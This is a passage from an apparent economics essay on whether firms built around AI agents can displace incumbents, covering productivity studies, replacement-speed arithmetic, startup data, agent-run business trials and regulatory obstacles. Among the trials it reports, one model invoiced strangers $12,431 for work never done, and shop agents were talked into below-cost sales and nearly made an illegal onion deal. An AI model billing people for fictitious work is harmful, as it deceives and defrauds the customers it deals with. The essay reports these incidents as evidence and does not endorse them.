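But replacement seems to matter more when an economy is growing fast. *Firm Entry and Exit and Aggregate Growth* (Asturias, Hur and colleagues, 2015) applied Foster's formula to factories in Chile and South Korea and found that entry and exit accounted for a larger fraction of productivity growth when the economy was growing rapidly. If AI brings growth that fast or faster, the American figures may understate how much replacement there will be.

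Even a correct division of growth leaves out how competition affects surviving firms. The steel mills might not have retooled without competition from the mini-mills, but the formula counts their improvement as entirely their own. Disney and colleagues found that competition made surviving British plants more productive and concluded that the accounting figures understate the importance of replacement.

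### Innovation by incumbents

In their revised estimates for *How Destructive is Innovation?* (2016), Garcia-Macia, Hsieh and Klenow found that incumbents' improvements to their own products were the largest source of US productivity growth throughout the period from 1983 to 2013. This seems to contradict the retail studies. The researchers used employment records of nearly all private nonfarm businesses to distinguish these improvements from creative destruction, in which a firm takes over a competitor's product by improving on it, and from the invention of wholly new products.

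| Source of growth | 1983–1993 | 1993–2003 | 2003–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbents improving their own products | 59% | 64% | 73% |
| Creative destruction | 28% | 28% | 23% |
| New products | 13% | 9% | 5% |

Firms less than five years old accounted for 32% of growth in the first period and 21% in the last, through creative destruction and new products together.

No census records these innovations, so the three economists inferred them from changes in the size of firms. In their model, better products attract more customers, and a firm needs more staff to serve them. The typical improvement in the first period made a product 7.5% better, which raises the number of people employed to supply it by about 24% if nothing else changes. A firm that takes over a competitor's product grows far more because it gains all of that product's sales. If it had only one product before, it roughly doubles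 in size, and the competitor may have to close.

Creative destruction should produce large jumps and collapses in employment, while firms that improve their own products should grow by modest amounts. Modest changes are far more common in the records than they would be under creative destruction alone. Closure rates don't fit creative destruction alone either. About 6% of large firms closed each year, compared with 8% of small ones. If firms were large only because they had many products, a firm sixteen times the usual size would almost never lose all of them within a few years.

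The inference assumes that employment rises with a firm's success, which is a weak assumption for AI. An AI-native insurer could win half a market with very few employees, and a model based on employment would show little innovation by the newcomer. Garcia-Macia and colleagues ran a related check on factories by estimating how employment would have changed if it had followed each firm's productivity. In that estimate, firms that grew less than threefold produced 32% of new jobs, compared with 50% in the actual employment records. The lower share is consistent with more creative destruction than their main estimate.

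### Why both findings can be right

Foster's formula tracks individual shops, while Garcia-Macia's main calculation tracks whole firms. If a chain with 1,000 shops closes its 50 worst and opens 60 better ones, Foster's formula counts the resulting gain as net entry. Garcia-Macia's model counts it as a firm improving its own products, because the chain's total employment has hardly changed.

The employment records support this reading. Between 2003 and 2013, firms created new jobs equal to 32.5% of employment in a typical five-year period. When Garcia-Macia and colleagues excluded establishments that had opened or closed, the figure fell to 10.1%. Openings and closings therefore accounted for most of the movement of jobs, even though Garcia-Macia and colleagues concluded from the same data that incumbents do most of the innovating.

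The studies also measure different things. When shop C closed in the hypothetical town, average productivity rose even though nobody had invented anything. The decomposition rightly includes this gain, but a study of who innovates does not measure it. Retail in the 1990s was also an extreme case, while the estimates for incumbents cover nearly the whole private economy.

Garcia-Macia et al. count any firm at least five years old as an incumbent, so a large share of growth from incumbents does not show that firms from before a new technology adapted to it. An AI-native firm founded in 2024 would become an incumbent in 2029, and its later product improvements would count as growth from incumbents, even though it had never had an older way of working to give up.

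In *Innovative Growth Accounting*, Klenow and Li (2021) used data on plant openings, closings and growth to attribute almost half of US growth from 1982 to 2013 to firms up to five years old, about three times those firms' share of employment. Large established firms had a quarter of employment but contributed a tenth of growth. But Klenow and Li also found that most growth came from firms improving their own products. Young firms probably did much of that improving after they entered the market.

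These results imply that older firms' share of the work is a poor predictor of how much they will contribute to economic change from AI. A small group of young firms can contribute a lot of growth. But older firms produced about half of growth in Klenow and Li's estimate, and more in Garcia-Macia's, so how quickly they adapt still matters.

### How many firms are new

According to Garcia-Macia and colleagues, the share of US private-sector workers employed by firms less than five years old fell by about eight percentage points between 1983–1993 and 2003–2013, to about 15%. This decline accounted for about two-thirds of the fall in the rate at which American firms create jobs. Most young firms are also tiny, with an average of roughly ten workers, according to a 2025 VoxEU article by one of the same economists.

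The 15% figure gives a rough estimate of how fast firms are normally replaced. If new firms took that share of employment every five years, equally from firms of all ages, then in about 21 years half of all workers would be at firms that don't exist today. It would actually take longer, because young firms fail more often than old ones and so lose some of the employment they gained. Turnover was faster in retail, where the figures of Foster and colleagues imply that firms founded after 1987 had about a third of employment by 1997.

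However, most new firms are restaurants, builders and shops with no special advantage over competitors that work in much the same way. Their normal rate of turnover is therefore weak evidence of how fast firms with a much better technology could spread. Established firms already lose business quickly when a competitor offers something better. VoxEU reports that over five years, shrinking and closing firms lost more than 30% of all US jobs, mostly to direct competitors in the same industry.

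### How long replacement could take

A simple calculation gives an idea of how long firms with a large advantage would need. Let *E* be the output of the new kind of firm, *I* the output of incumbents, and *r* the difference between their growth rates, measured in logarithms. If *r* is constant, then after *t* years

*E*(*t*) / *I*(*t*) = (*E*(0) / *I*(0)) × e<sup>*rt*</sup>.

New firms with 1% of the market produce 1/99 as much as the incumbents, so to reach half the market, their output relative to the incumbents' has to grow by a factor of 99. This takes ln(99)/*r*, or about 4.6/*r* years.

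| *r* | Yearly rise in new firms' output relative to incumbents' | Years from 1% to 10% | Years from 1% to 50% | Years from 1% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 28% | 9.6 | 18.4 | 27.2 |
| 0.5 | 65% | 4.8 | 9.2 | 13.6 |
| 1 | 172% | 2.4 | 4.6 | 6.8 |

These numbers are illustrative, not industry forecasts, but they show that replacement usually takes years even when new firms grow much faster than old ones. AI-native insurers would have to increase their output relative to incumbents' about tenfold every year to go from 1% to half of the market in two years. Some AI companies have grown that fast while small, but sustaining that rate is much harder as they approach half of a large market. New firms that start with 0.1% of the market instead of 1% need another 2.3/*r* years, or 4.6 years at an *r* of 0.5.

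In one well-known upheaval, the four largest firms' share of sales among US warehouse clubs and similar general stores rose from 36% in 1987 to 58% in 1992, Foster and colleagues report. That corresponds to an *r* of about 0.18, at which a share would take more than 25 years to grow from 1% to 50%. The comparison is loose, because the four largest firms may have changed between the two dates, and because they were already big and firms usually grow faster when they are small.

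In practice *r* would probably fall as the new firms' share rose. Newcomers tend to win the easiest business first. Garcia-Macia and colleagues' model fit the employment records better when it allowed new firms to displace weaker products than average, and in that version the displaced products were 57% as good as the average product. Once the weak competitors are gone, each further customer has to come from a stronger one. The remaining incumbents also have more reason to copy the new methods, cut prices or buy the newcomers. But *r* could rise for a while if incumbents have large fixed costs, since losing customers raises their cost per remaining customer.

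Suppose *r* starts at 0.5 and falls in proportion to the incumbents' market share, so that it is 0.25 when they hold half the market and 0.05 when they hold a tenth. The new firms then take 11 years to grow from 1% to 50% of the market, only two years longer than with a constant *r*. But they take almost 32 years to reach 90%, compared with less than 14 with a constant *r*. The old insurers could lose half their market within about a decade and still serve a substantial minority of customers a generation later.

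## Whether firms built around AI agents can bypass incumbents

New firms that start with 1% of a market need about nine years to reach half of it if their output grows 65% a year relative to the incumbents'. Some people expect firms staffed by AI agents to grow much faster. If they are right, such firms could bypass the incumbents, and the inertia of old organizations would matter little.

### The case for bypass

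In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), an essay developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, Dwarkesh Patel imagines a company in which AIs do all the work, including management. He assumes future AIs that can do almost anything a person can. Patel was only 25% sure that the essay roughly described how such firms would work.

Hiring limits how fast an ordinary firm can grow. If an insurer with 100 claims handlers can recruit and train enough people to grow by half each year, it needs almost six years to reach 1,000. If an AI agent can settle claims, the insurer can run ten times as many copies as soon as it can pay for the computing power, and every copy has the skills of the original. Patel adds that a firm could copy whole teams that already work well together and replace thousands of middle managers with copies of an AI chief executive.

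Ordinary companies cannot copy themselves this way. Patel quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who asked why outstanding corporations don't clone themselves and take over every market, and answered that they consist of people, whom nobody can copy. Retail chains come closest, by repeating a successful format. In the US retail data, their new shops started out more productive than shops opened by new firms. A firm made of copied agents might likewise escape much of the liability of newness, because its staff would not have to learn their roles.

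Founding a firm also costs less if the founder needs fewer employees before the first sale. A new insurer has no claims department to reorganize and no forgotten rule about duty officers, so it avoids the cascade of changes that slows an incumbent.

Others have made the same argument to business audiences. In *The AI-Only Firm of the Future* (2025), the consulting firm BCG asked readers to imagine an insurance executive waking to a headline about a fully autonomous competitor. Lukas Petersson, who runs Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by giving them businesses to run, said that the danger to incumbents would come from companies with basically no people in them. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports Petersson's guesses that full replacement is zero years away for a vending machine company, perhaps two for something like Walmart and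 five for health care. Andon Labs also offers a platform for autonomous companies, so Petersson has a commercial interest in the idea.

An established insurer can rent the same AI agents as a startup and run as many copies. Low startup costs help every newcomer, so each one faces more competitors. The only advantage unique to new firms is that they have no existing organization to change. The argument that they can bypass incumbents therefore depends on how much this advantage is worth compared with what incumbents already have.

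### How large a firm of copies can grow

Patel assumes that copies of an AI would work together almost without friction. In *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), Imas, Koh and Legg of Google DeepMind use an economic model to show how much depends on this assumption. They present their results as scenarios that follow from the model's assumptions, not as forecasts.

In their main example, output per worker in a firm of *m* workers, whether people or AI copies, is

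*F*/*m* = *L* × e<sup>1.75*m*/(1+*m*)</sup> × (1 + *m*)<sup>*k*−1</sup>.

*L* is the firm's competence at its tasks, and *k* is how well its members coordinate. The middle factor is the gain from dividing up the work, which levels off as the firm grows. The last factor is the output lost to keeping everyone coordinated. If *k* is below 1, this loss eventually outweighs the gain, and output per worker is highest at a size of 1.75/(1 − *k*) − 1.

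| Coordination (*k*) | Most productive size of firm |
|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 workers |
| 0.90 | 16 or 17 |
| 0.97 | 57 |
| 0.99 | 174 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

The formula for firm size doesn't include competence. An AI that excelled at every task but coordinated no better than people would raise output per worker without making firms larger. Patel's giant firm of AI copies requires *k* to reach 1.

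Today's agents seem well short of that. Imas and his co-authors cite research in which groups of AI agents failed on 41% to 87% of tasks, often because they misunderstood one another or lost information when handing over work. They also cite Noam Brown of OpenAI, who attributed less than a tenth of recent breakthroughs to coordination among agents and the rest to single agents that can work for longer.

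Copies of an AI also share its weaknesses. In the model, a coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer scores the reverse. Competence is the harmonic mean of the two skills, which penalizes a weak spot, so either specialist alone scores 1.8. A team with equal numbers of both averages 5 at each task and scores 5. An AI that scores 3 at both tasks is better than any of these people working alone, but a firm of its copies produces less per worker than a mixed team of the same size that coordinates equally well. An incumbent with a varied staff can therefore stay ahead of an AI that outperforms most of its employees individually. The AI does add a cheap supply of labor. When an AI of roughly average human ability enters this economy, specialists' wages fall from 4.15 to 2.90, although everyone keeps their job.

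Imas and colleagues also work out what happens as the AI improves. If people and AI work in the same firm, the firm replaces its specialists gradually. If firms of people compete with AI-only firms, all twelve specialists stay employed until the AI firms become slightly cheaper, and then they all lose their jobs at once. The second case is the bypass that Patel and Petersson have in mind.

But the model compares the economy at different levels of AI ability, not over time. It assumes that at each level new firms enter immediately and customers buy from whoever is cheapest. It shows that a small improvement in AI could remove the incumbents' cost advantage, but not how many years their customers would then take to leave, which depends on factors the model leaves out.

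### What AI-native startups look like

The best description of actual AI-native firms is Kim and Koning's *AI-Native Firms* (2026). They studied startups that went through Y Combinator (a programme that funds and advises new companies) between 2020 and 2024, and US startups that received their first venture capital in those years. They classified each startup as AI-native or not, linked it to data on its employees, and compared it with other startups in the same industry and year.

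AI-native startups were 25% smaller than other startups. Their share of engineers was 13% larger, and their shares of managers and entry-level workers were each about 15% smaller. The Next Web's *AI-native startups hire fewer juniors and more elites, Harvard study finds* reports that their share of senior workers was 20% higher. Investors valued the AI-native startups about as highly as the others.

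The percentages for managers and juniors are relative differences, so the gap is smaller than it may sound. If an ordinary startup has 20 employees and 20% of them are managers, it has four managers. The equivalent AI-native startup has 15 employees, and 17% of them, or two or three, are managers. It is a leaner version of an ordinary company, and people still run it and do much of its work.

Equal valuations with 25% fewer staff imply a third more value per employee. But a valuation is what investors expect a company to be worth, and investors have been enthusiastic about anything to do with AI. If they paid a third more for an AI-native startup than for an equally promising company without the label, that premium would explain the whole difference. Sales would be a better measure of what these firms produce. The comparison also can't separate the effect of being AI-native from the effect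 of who founds such firms, and it covers only startups that attracted investors, a small and unusual share of new companies.

Many of these startups do not compete with incumbents. Kim and Koning distinguish firms that use AI in their own work from firms that build it into what they sell, and find that building it into products is a primary way startups do knowledge work without large teams. According to The Next Web, these products let customers automate work that once required teams. The customers may well be established companies, in which case the startup is their supplier.

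### How startups changed after ChatGPT

In *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship*, Gupta, Qian and colleagues (2026) followed 94,789 US startups founded between 2018 and 2021, with 11 employees on average. None was built around ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022, so the study shows how quickly young firms adapted but provides little evidence about firms that had AI from the beginning.

The researchers looked up each startup's job titles in online résumés from just before ChatGPT's release and estimated its exposure, the share of its tasks that generative AI could affect. They compared startups with higher and lower exposure before and after the release. A startup with 100% exposure would have lost about 8% of its employees relative to one with none. Most of the fall came from people leaving, while hiring hardly changed.

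Full exposure is far outside the range of the data. The average startup had an exposure of 31%, and startups typically differed by ten percentage points, which corresponds to a 0.8% difference in employment. The estimated fall in employment for the median startup is either 3.1% or 2.4%, because the paper gives two figures for median exposure.

The exposed startups also seem to have become more productive. At full exposure, their contributions to the programming site GitHub rose by 64%, their chance of raising venture capital rose by 21%, and their total capital raised grew by about 50%. These figures have the same problem of scale, and the researchers could match only a fifth of the startups to GitHub. Startups whose founders had a computer science degree cut employment by about 19% at full exposure, compared with 3–5% for startups with non-technical founders. Like the experiment with 515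 startups, this difference suggests that knowing how to use AI matters even in a young firm.

AI may not have caused all of this. Job titles indicate which tasks AI might do, not whether a firm used it, although exposed startups began mentioning AI tools more often in their job advertisements. Employment began to fall in the first quarter after ChatGPT's release, which is very soon for firms to have reorganized around a new product, and technology companies were laying off staff in the same months. Gupta and colleagues got similar results when they excluded technology industries and venture-backed startups, so those layoffs are probably not the main explanation.

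Comparing young firms with older ones bears more directly on inertia. Among about 465,000 US firms, employment at full exposure to AI fell by about 12% in firms up to five years old and by about 3% in large firms over 25 years old. Firms aged 6 to 25 showed no clear change. Young firms tend to hire and fire more in response to any shock, so the gap only partly reflects differences in how firms used AI.

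To see whether AI led to more new firms, the researchers divided the economy into 8,665 markets, each an industry in one state. Relative to the other markets, those with above-median exposure to AI saw a 6% increase in startups founded per quarter. The number of active startups in those markets rose by only about 1%, and the new ones were about 7% smaller. Total startup employment did not clearly change. AI had made it somewhat easier to found a company by early 2025, but the increase is very small compared with what newcomers would need to displace incumbents within a few years. The data end before the much more capable agents of 2026.

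### How close agent-native firms are

Agent-native firms, in which AI agents do most of the operating work, would be a much bigger departure than the startups in these two studies. One sign that such firms are getting closer is the rise in scores on the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI on real freelance projects. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, and Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3% by November 2026.

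Suppose an agent costs almost nothing to run, and a person can check a finished project for a tenth of the cost of doing it by hand and always notices a failure. A firm could let the agent try every project first and have people redo the failures. At a 2.5% success rate, the average project would cost 0.1 + 0.975 = 1.075 times as much as before, so using the agent would waste money. At 41.3%, it would cost 0.1 + 0.587 = 0.687 times as much, a saving of 31%.

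That saving goes to a firm with experts who can check and redo the work. An agent-native firm without them would deliver substandard work on most of its projects. Such progress should therefore first help AI-native startups with a few senior employees, and it also helps incumbents, which employ plenty of experts. The index also starts from a client with a project and a budget, whom a business would have to find.

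Trials in which agents run a whole business directly test whether firms built around AI agents can bypass incumbents. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop lost money, partly because staff talked Claude into selling them metal cubes at far below cost.

The results improved in the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025. Newer models ran the shop with better tools, such as a stock system that always showed what each item had cost, and weeks with a loss became rare. One of the most useful changes was a procedure that required the agent to look up prices and delivery times before answering a request. Previously, it had just offered a low price and an optimistic date. Anthropic said it had rediscovered that "bureaucracy matters". So an agent-native firm also needs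 routines to be reliable, as Hannan and Freeman's theory would predict, although its owners can change them by rewriting a prompt.

Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive to keep the shopkeeper disciplined. It cut discounts by about 80%, but it tripled refunds and approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents ran on the same model and had many of the same blind spots. They were ready to agree a price for a large amount of onions months in advance until an employee told them this was illegal, as it has been in the United States since 1958. People stocked the shelves and delivered the goods.

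Andon Labs later opened a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm, both managed by agents. Luna, the shop's agent, hired two full-time workers, who are formally employees of Andon Labs. Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles* reports that the rent was $7,500 a month and that the shop had lost around $13,000 early on. It was still losing money in September 2026, according to Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes how Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after being reminded of the policy it had written itself. The café makes fewer than ten sales on most days, and on many of those days running its agent costs at least as much as the café takes in, according to *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti,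 2026).

Many small shops and cafés with human managers also lose money, and the trials of agent-run shops had no human-run shop for comparison. Online-only businesses are a fairer test because agents can do nearly all the work. In Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, the company put an agent in charge of a working iPhone app for 24 hours. The app went from 61 users to 66 and earned no new revenue. The agent made some real improvements to the code but spent much of the day looking for a way to reach customers.

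The same model had done well in a simulation, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, where models run an imaginary vending machine business for a year. GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $9,600 and the newer GPT-6 Astra with about $15,500. The simulation supplies the customers, which may be why success there has not carried over.

In *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), Bottleneck Labs gave seven leading models $300 each and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. None of them had any revenue. One invoiced strangers $12,431 for work it had never done, and Bottleneck Labs immediately cancelled the invoices.

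In the most recent trial, three of the strongest models available each started five online businesses on November 30, 2026, with $1,000 per business and no human help (Faisal 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). The models had bank accounts, web hosting and a way to take payments, but could not send unsolicited messages. The table totals the results for each business from Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*.

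| Model | Sales from five businesses | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

All 15 businesses lost money over the 77 hours, and the model with the smallest losses sold nothing and lost less only because it spent less on advertising. But few people would make a profit in the first three days of a new business either. A year-long trial that also gave human founders the same money would be a much better test of whether agents can build a company.

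In these trials, the agents could set up a website, take payments and improve an app, but they found it much harder to get anyone to buy. The business that Petersson considers their best is an office vending machine, which has customers walking past it every day.

### What incumbents already have

An established insurer already has the customers that the agents in these trials were looking for. To see what that is worth, suppose an average policy costs $1,200 a year, 10% of which pays for handling claims, and AI agents cut that share to 2%. This saves $96 per policy each year. A newcomer that spends $400 on advertising and sales to win each customer needs more than four years of these savings to recover the money, even if it uses none of them to lower prices. The established insurer keeps the $96 from the first year, provided it can reorganize its claims department.

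The incumbent's advantage is large when AI makes the product only slightly cheaper, but it shrinks if AI makes the product much cheaper or much better, because customers then seek out the newcomer. It also shrinks with every year the incumbent takes to reorganize.

Data may also protect incumbents. Patel's essay, which argues for the power of automated firms, also predicts that once anyone can copy skilled labour, a firm's main protection will be its industry-specific knowledge and data. General Motors could copy engineers as good as Tesla's, but it would still lack Tesla's self-driving model and the driving records behind it. Similarly, an old insurer has decades of claims records that a newcomer cannot buy. These records are less useful if they are scattered across old systems in a form that agents can't use, and sorting them out is part of the reorganization that incumbents are slow to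 complete.

Incumbents usually have more capital too. Gupta and his co-authors found that after ChatGPT's release, venture capital firms with more exposed portfolios made about 8% more first investments, but these were about 12% smaller. Lower founding costs seem to have produced more newcomers with less money each. A smaller investment is enough to try out a product, but taking a large share of the insurance market requires money for advertising and claims.

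AI-native startups also depend on companies like OpenAI and Anthropic for their models. These developers sell the same models to incumbents and can offer competing products themselves. Andon Labs anticipated this in its trial by ruling out anything a customer could get by asking a chatbot. That rule would exclude more products as models improve. OpenAI's records of ChatGPT Enterprise show that large companies already buy directly from a developer. A startup therefore has to offer more than access to a good model. The records don't prove that startups lost business, because a large company can buy from both a developer and a startup.

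### Buying the newcomer

An incumbent can also buy a newcomer that threatens it. Suppose an insurer earns $100 million a year, and competition from a newcomer would cut that to $60 million while the newcomer earned $20 million. If the two merged, they would earn $100 million a year together instead of $80 million. The newcomer's owners would gain from selling for anything worth more than $20 million a year, and the insurer would gain from paying anything less than $40 million a year, so they have good reason to agree on a sale.

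The effect on deployment depends on what the insurer does next. It might move its own customers to the newcomer's system, which would spread the new method much faster than the newcomer could have by advertising. It might close the newcomer to protect its existing business. Or it might try to merge the newcomer with its old departments and lose what made it valuable, much as Baring Brothers lost control of its securities business after 1992.

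If founding a firm becomes very cheap, as the bypass argument assumes, incumbents can't suppress new methods by buying competitors and closing them. Another founder can start a similar company the next month, perhaps hoping to sell it to the same incumbent. Incumbents could still gain by buying newcomers for their technology or staff, and they would have more companies to choose from.

### Contracting the work out

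An incumbent can automate its work without reorganizing or buying another company by paying an AI-native firm to do it. An established insurer, for example, might keep its brand, licences and customers while paying an outside firm for each claim the firm's agents settle. Neither firm then has to win the other's customers.

*The Org Chart Lean Spent Decades Flattening, AI Just Skipped* describes FazeShift, a firm from Kim and Koning's study that is built around AI agents. FazeShift handles accounts receivable, making sure that a company's customers pay their bills. An ordinary software supplier would need staff to adapt its product to each client's special cases and to sort out whatever the software could not handle. At FazeShift, AI agents do both. The client gets the result without having to build an AI system or learn to manage one.

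An insurer that contracts out claims handling to a firm built around AI agents could avoid many of the further changes that follow from changing its own claims department. Companies have contracted out payroll, call centres and debt collection for decades, so they already have rules for approving a supplier, checking a sample of its work and ending the contract. Finance and audit may find it easier to apply those rules than to write new ones for agents inside the firm. The insurer still has to give the supplier access to its files, decide which claims people must see, and decide what to do about the employees who used to handle claims.

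A supplier of this kind can also grow faster than a competing insurer, which needs years to persuade millions of households to switch one by one. If ten insurers have most of the market, a supplier could settle most of the country's claims after signing ten contracts, although each may take a long time to negotiate.

Contracting out probably saves less than a full reorganization, because the supplier automates the work as it already exists. Factory owners did something similar when they replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor and kept the old shafts and belts. Suppose an insurer can either contract out in six months and then save 4% of premiums a year, or rebuild the whole business in three years and then save 8% a year. Even if rebuilding costs nothing, its total savings catch up only five and a half years from the start. A manager who expects AI to change completely within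 that time would have good reason to choose the contract and let the supplier keep up with new models.

This arrangement is convenient, but it makes the insurer dependent on the supplier. The supplier learns how to judge claims as the insurer loses the people who knew how. As resource dependence theory would suggest, the supplier can then demand a higher price, or use what it has learned to open its own insurance company. An incumbent might guard against this by dividing its claims between two suppliers.

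Contracting out is also easy to overlook in the statistics. If another company's AI agents settled all of an insurer's claims, the insurer could truthfully tell the Census Bureau that it doesn't use AI. Its output per employee would rise, and a study that separates growth within existing firms from growth due to new ones would count the gain as the insurer's own improvement, even though a new firm did the work and the insurer changed little.

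If many incumbents take this route, the delay *D*(*y*) could be short for the first few percent of extra output, which come from automating existing work one department at a time. The delay could be much longer for gains that require a different kind of insurer, because an incumbent already saving money through its supplier has less reason to rebuild.

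## Obstacles that new firms face as well

A firm built around AI agents has no old departments to reorganize, but it may still need a licence, someone to answer for its mistakes, customers who trust it and enough computing power. If new insurers designed around AI replaced every insurer in the country overnight, any obstacles that still slowed them would not be inertia. The delay *D*(*y*) is defined by comparing two histories, and waits caused by these obstacles cancel out because they appear in both.

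### Licences and professional rules

Doctronic, a US company, has an AI system that renews existing prescriptions, a task that normally requires a licensed prescriber. According to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to renew prescriptions. Utah waived those requirements, and the US Food and Drug Administration signalled that it did not plan to intervene. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) explains that the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic if the company follows a contract that includes safety and privacy protections.

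The agreement dates from January 2026. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes its three phases, in which doctors review first every case, then 10% of cases, and finally a random sample. *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reports that the pilot was still in its first phase in November. If a review takes three minutes, a doctor can review 20 renewals an hour in the first phase, however good the AI is. In the second phase, an hour of reviewing would cover 200 renewals.

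In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It referred the other 28% to doctors, who considered 31% of these referrals too cautious. The AI and the first doctor therefore disagreed in about 15% of all cases. The sample was small, and the doctors worked for Doctronic. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents but no robust evidence of benefits.

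A better model would probably disagree with doctors less often, but proving that it is safe takes time. To be 95% confident that serious errors occur in fewer than one renewal in 10,000, a regulator would need to see about 30,000 renewals without a serious error. At 1,000 renewals a month, that takes two and a half years. A new firm with few patients would collect this evidence more slowly than a large hospital group. If regulators treat each new model as a new product, rapid progress in AI could also force firms to restart the count.

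Firms may also have to satisfy a different regulator in each state. Tanner reports that state legislators introduced more than 280 bills on AI in health care in the first half of 2026, and that 33 had become law in 22 states by the end of July. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, warned that companies may decide smaller states are "not worth it". This obstacle may be harder for a startup, which has fewer lawyers than a national hospital chain.

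Changes in the law can shorten these waits. In October, Utah approved a one-year programme in which an AI system issues first prescriptions for mild to moderate acne. TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026) says in its headline that the system prescribes without direct human oversight, but WBAP's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) reports that doctors must still review every case.

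A model bill from the Cicero Institute, a policy group, would go much further, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026). It would give a state 90 days to decide on an AI provider's application. If the state missed the deadline, the company would automatically receive a two-year provisional licence based on its own sworn statement. Legislators in Idaho and Iowa introduced earlier versions in 2026, but neither passed. In *Who can be licensed as a physician?*, the American Medical Association takes the opposite position, that AI cannot hold a physician's licence.

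### Someone to answer for mistakes

A doctor's licence binds a person whom the authorities can question and discipline. Nonalgorithmic objects that the licence under the Cicero bill would bind a company, and that the doctor it names as medical director would not automatically be liable for what the AI does. The AMA would instead hold developers responsible for what they build, health systems for where and how they use it, and doctors for the judgment they can meaningfully exercise. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, reports that the proposal also targets indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts, which settle who covers the other side's losses. Many doctors would like more protection than that. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, reports that increasingly sophisticated AI is making it less clear what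 counts as negligence.

Until courts or legislators settle who is liable for an AI system's mistakes, a hospital that buys the system can't tell what those mistakes will cost it. If one decision in 100,000 leads to an award of $1 million, liability adds an average of $10 to the cost of each decision. A model that makes a tenth as many such errors cuts this to $1, so progress in AI lowers the average cost of liability. But the first award could still ruin a startup with $1 million in the bank, so its promise to cover a hospital's losses is worth little without insurance. An established supplier can make the same promise more credibly, even if its software is worse.

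### Customers and their contracts

Business customers often can't switch suppliers immediately. Suppose companies buy customer service on three-year contracts that expire evenly over time. A new supplier that won every expiring contract would need 18 months to reach half the market. If it won one in five, it would have less than 7% of the market after a year. Being able to copy an AI agent in minutes doesn't change when those contracts end. Better AI would speed up switching only if it saved customers enough to make paying to leave early worthwhile.

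Some of this delay is the customer's inertia. If a hospital takes a year to choose a supplier because five committees have to approve the purchase, a hospital without those committees would buy sooner. But even a newly founded hospital would want to see a supplier's record, and a supplier founded last month doesn't have one. A patient's reluctance to take medical advice from software isn't organizational inertia either, though it may fade quickly. One of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that repeat use was "off the charts", but repeat users had already been willing to try the service once.

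### Laboratories and computing power

A drug company founded today needs laboratories as much as an old one does. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes automated laboratories as expensive, still early in development and suited to only some fields. Even in an automated laboratory, cells need time to grow. The Stanford data scientist James Zou told Hall in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that automation works mostly for some chemistry experiments and is much harder for work with animals. AI can help design the equipment and plan its use, but a startup still has to build or rent it.

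Computing power limits firms of agents in particular, because they grow by running more copies. Google DeepMind expects laboratories to spend more on agents in total even as the cost of a given capability falls fast, because agents will take on longer and more complex tasks. If better software halves the computing needed per task each year while the number of tasks customers want triples, the total need still rises by 50% a year. Computing power can therefore stay just as scarce even as each task needs less of it. When chips are short, the least profitable uses have to wait, at new firms as well as old ones.

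### Work that AI does not yet speed up

Speeding up one stage of work often moves the delay to the next. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) found this in *AI in Science*, a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech that surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. But 44% said that over the previous two years their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research, such as experiments or data collection. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Hall notes that the researchers recruited the scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users.

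Checking the AI's work also takes time. Of the scientists who saved time with AI, 46% spent more than a quarter of it checking outputs. Someone who saves seven hours and spends a quarter of them checking still gains more than five. In some fields, though, checking means running an experiment. Codreanu said in an interview with Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that researchers in computational fields can test an idea on a computer, while those in health and life sciences need a laboratory.

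Two hypothetical year-long projects illustrate how much this matters. The first needs four months of desk work (reading, planning and analysis) and eight months of experiments, while the second needs eleven months of desk work and one month of checks. AI speeds up only the desk work, so it can save more time on the second project.

| Speed of desk work | Length of the laboratory project | Length of the desk project |
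|---|---|---|
| As before | 12 months | 12 months |
| Twice as fast | 10 months | 6.5 months |
| Ten times as fast | 8.4 months | 2.1 months |
| Instant | 8 months | 1 month |

A new laboratory would face the same eight months. Scientists currently use AI mostly for desk work. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied the ChatGPT messages of 1,819 academic scientists and found that reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's use.

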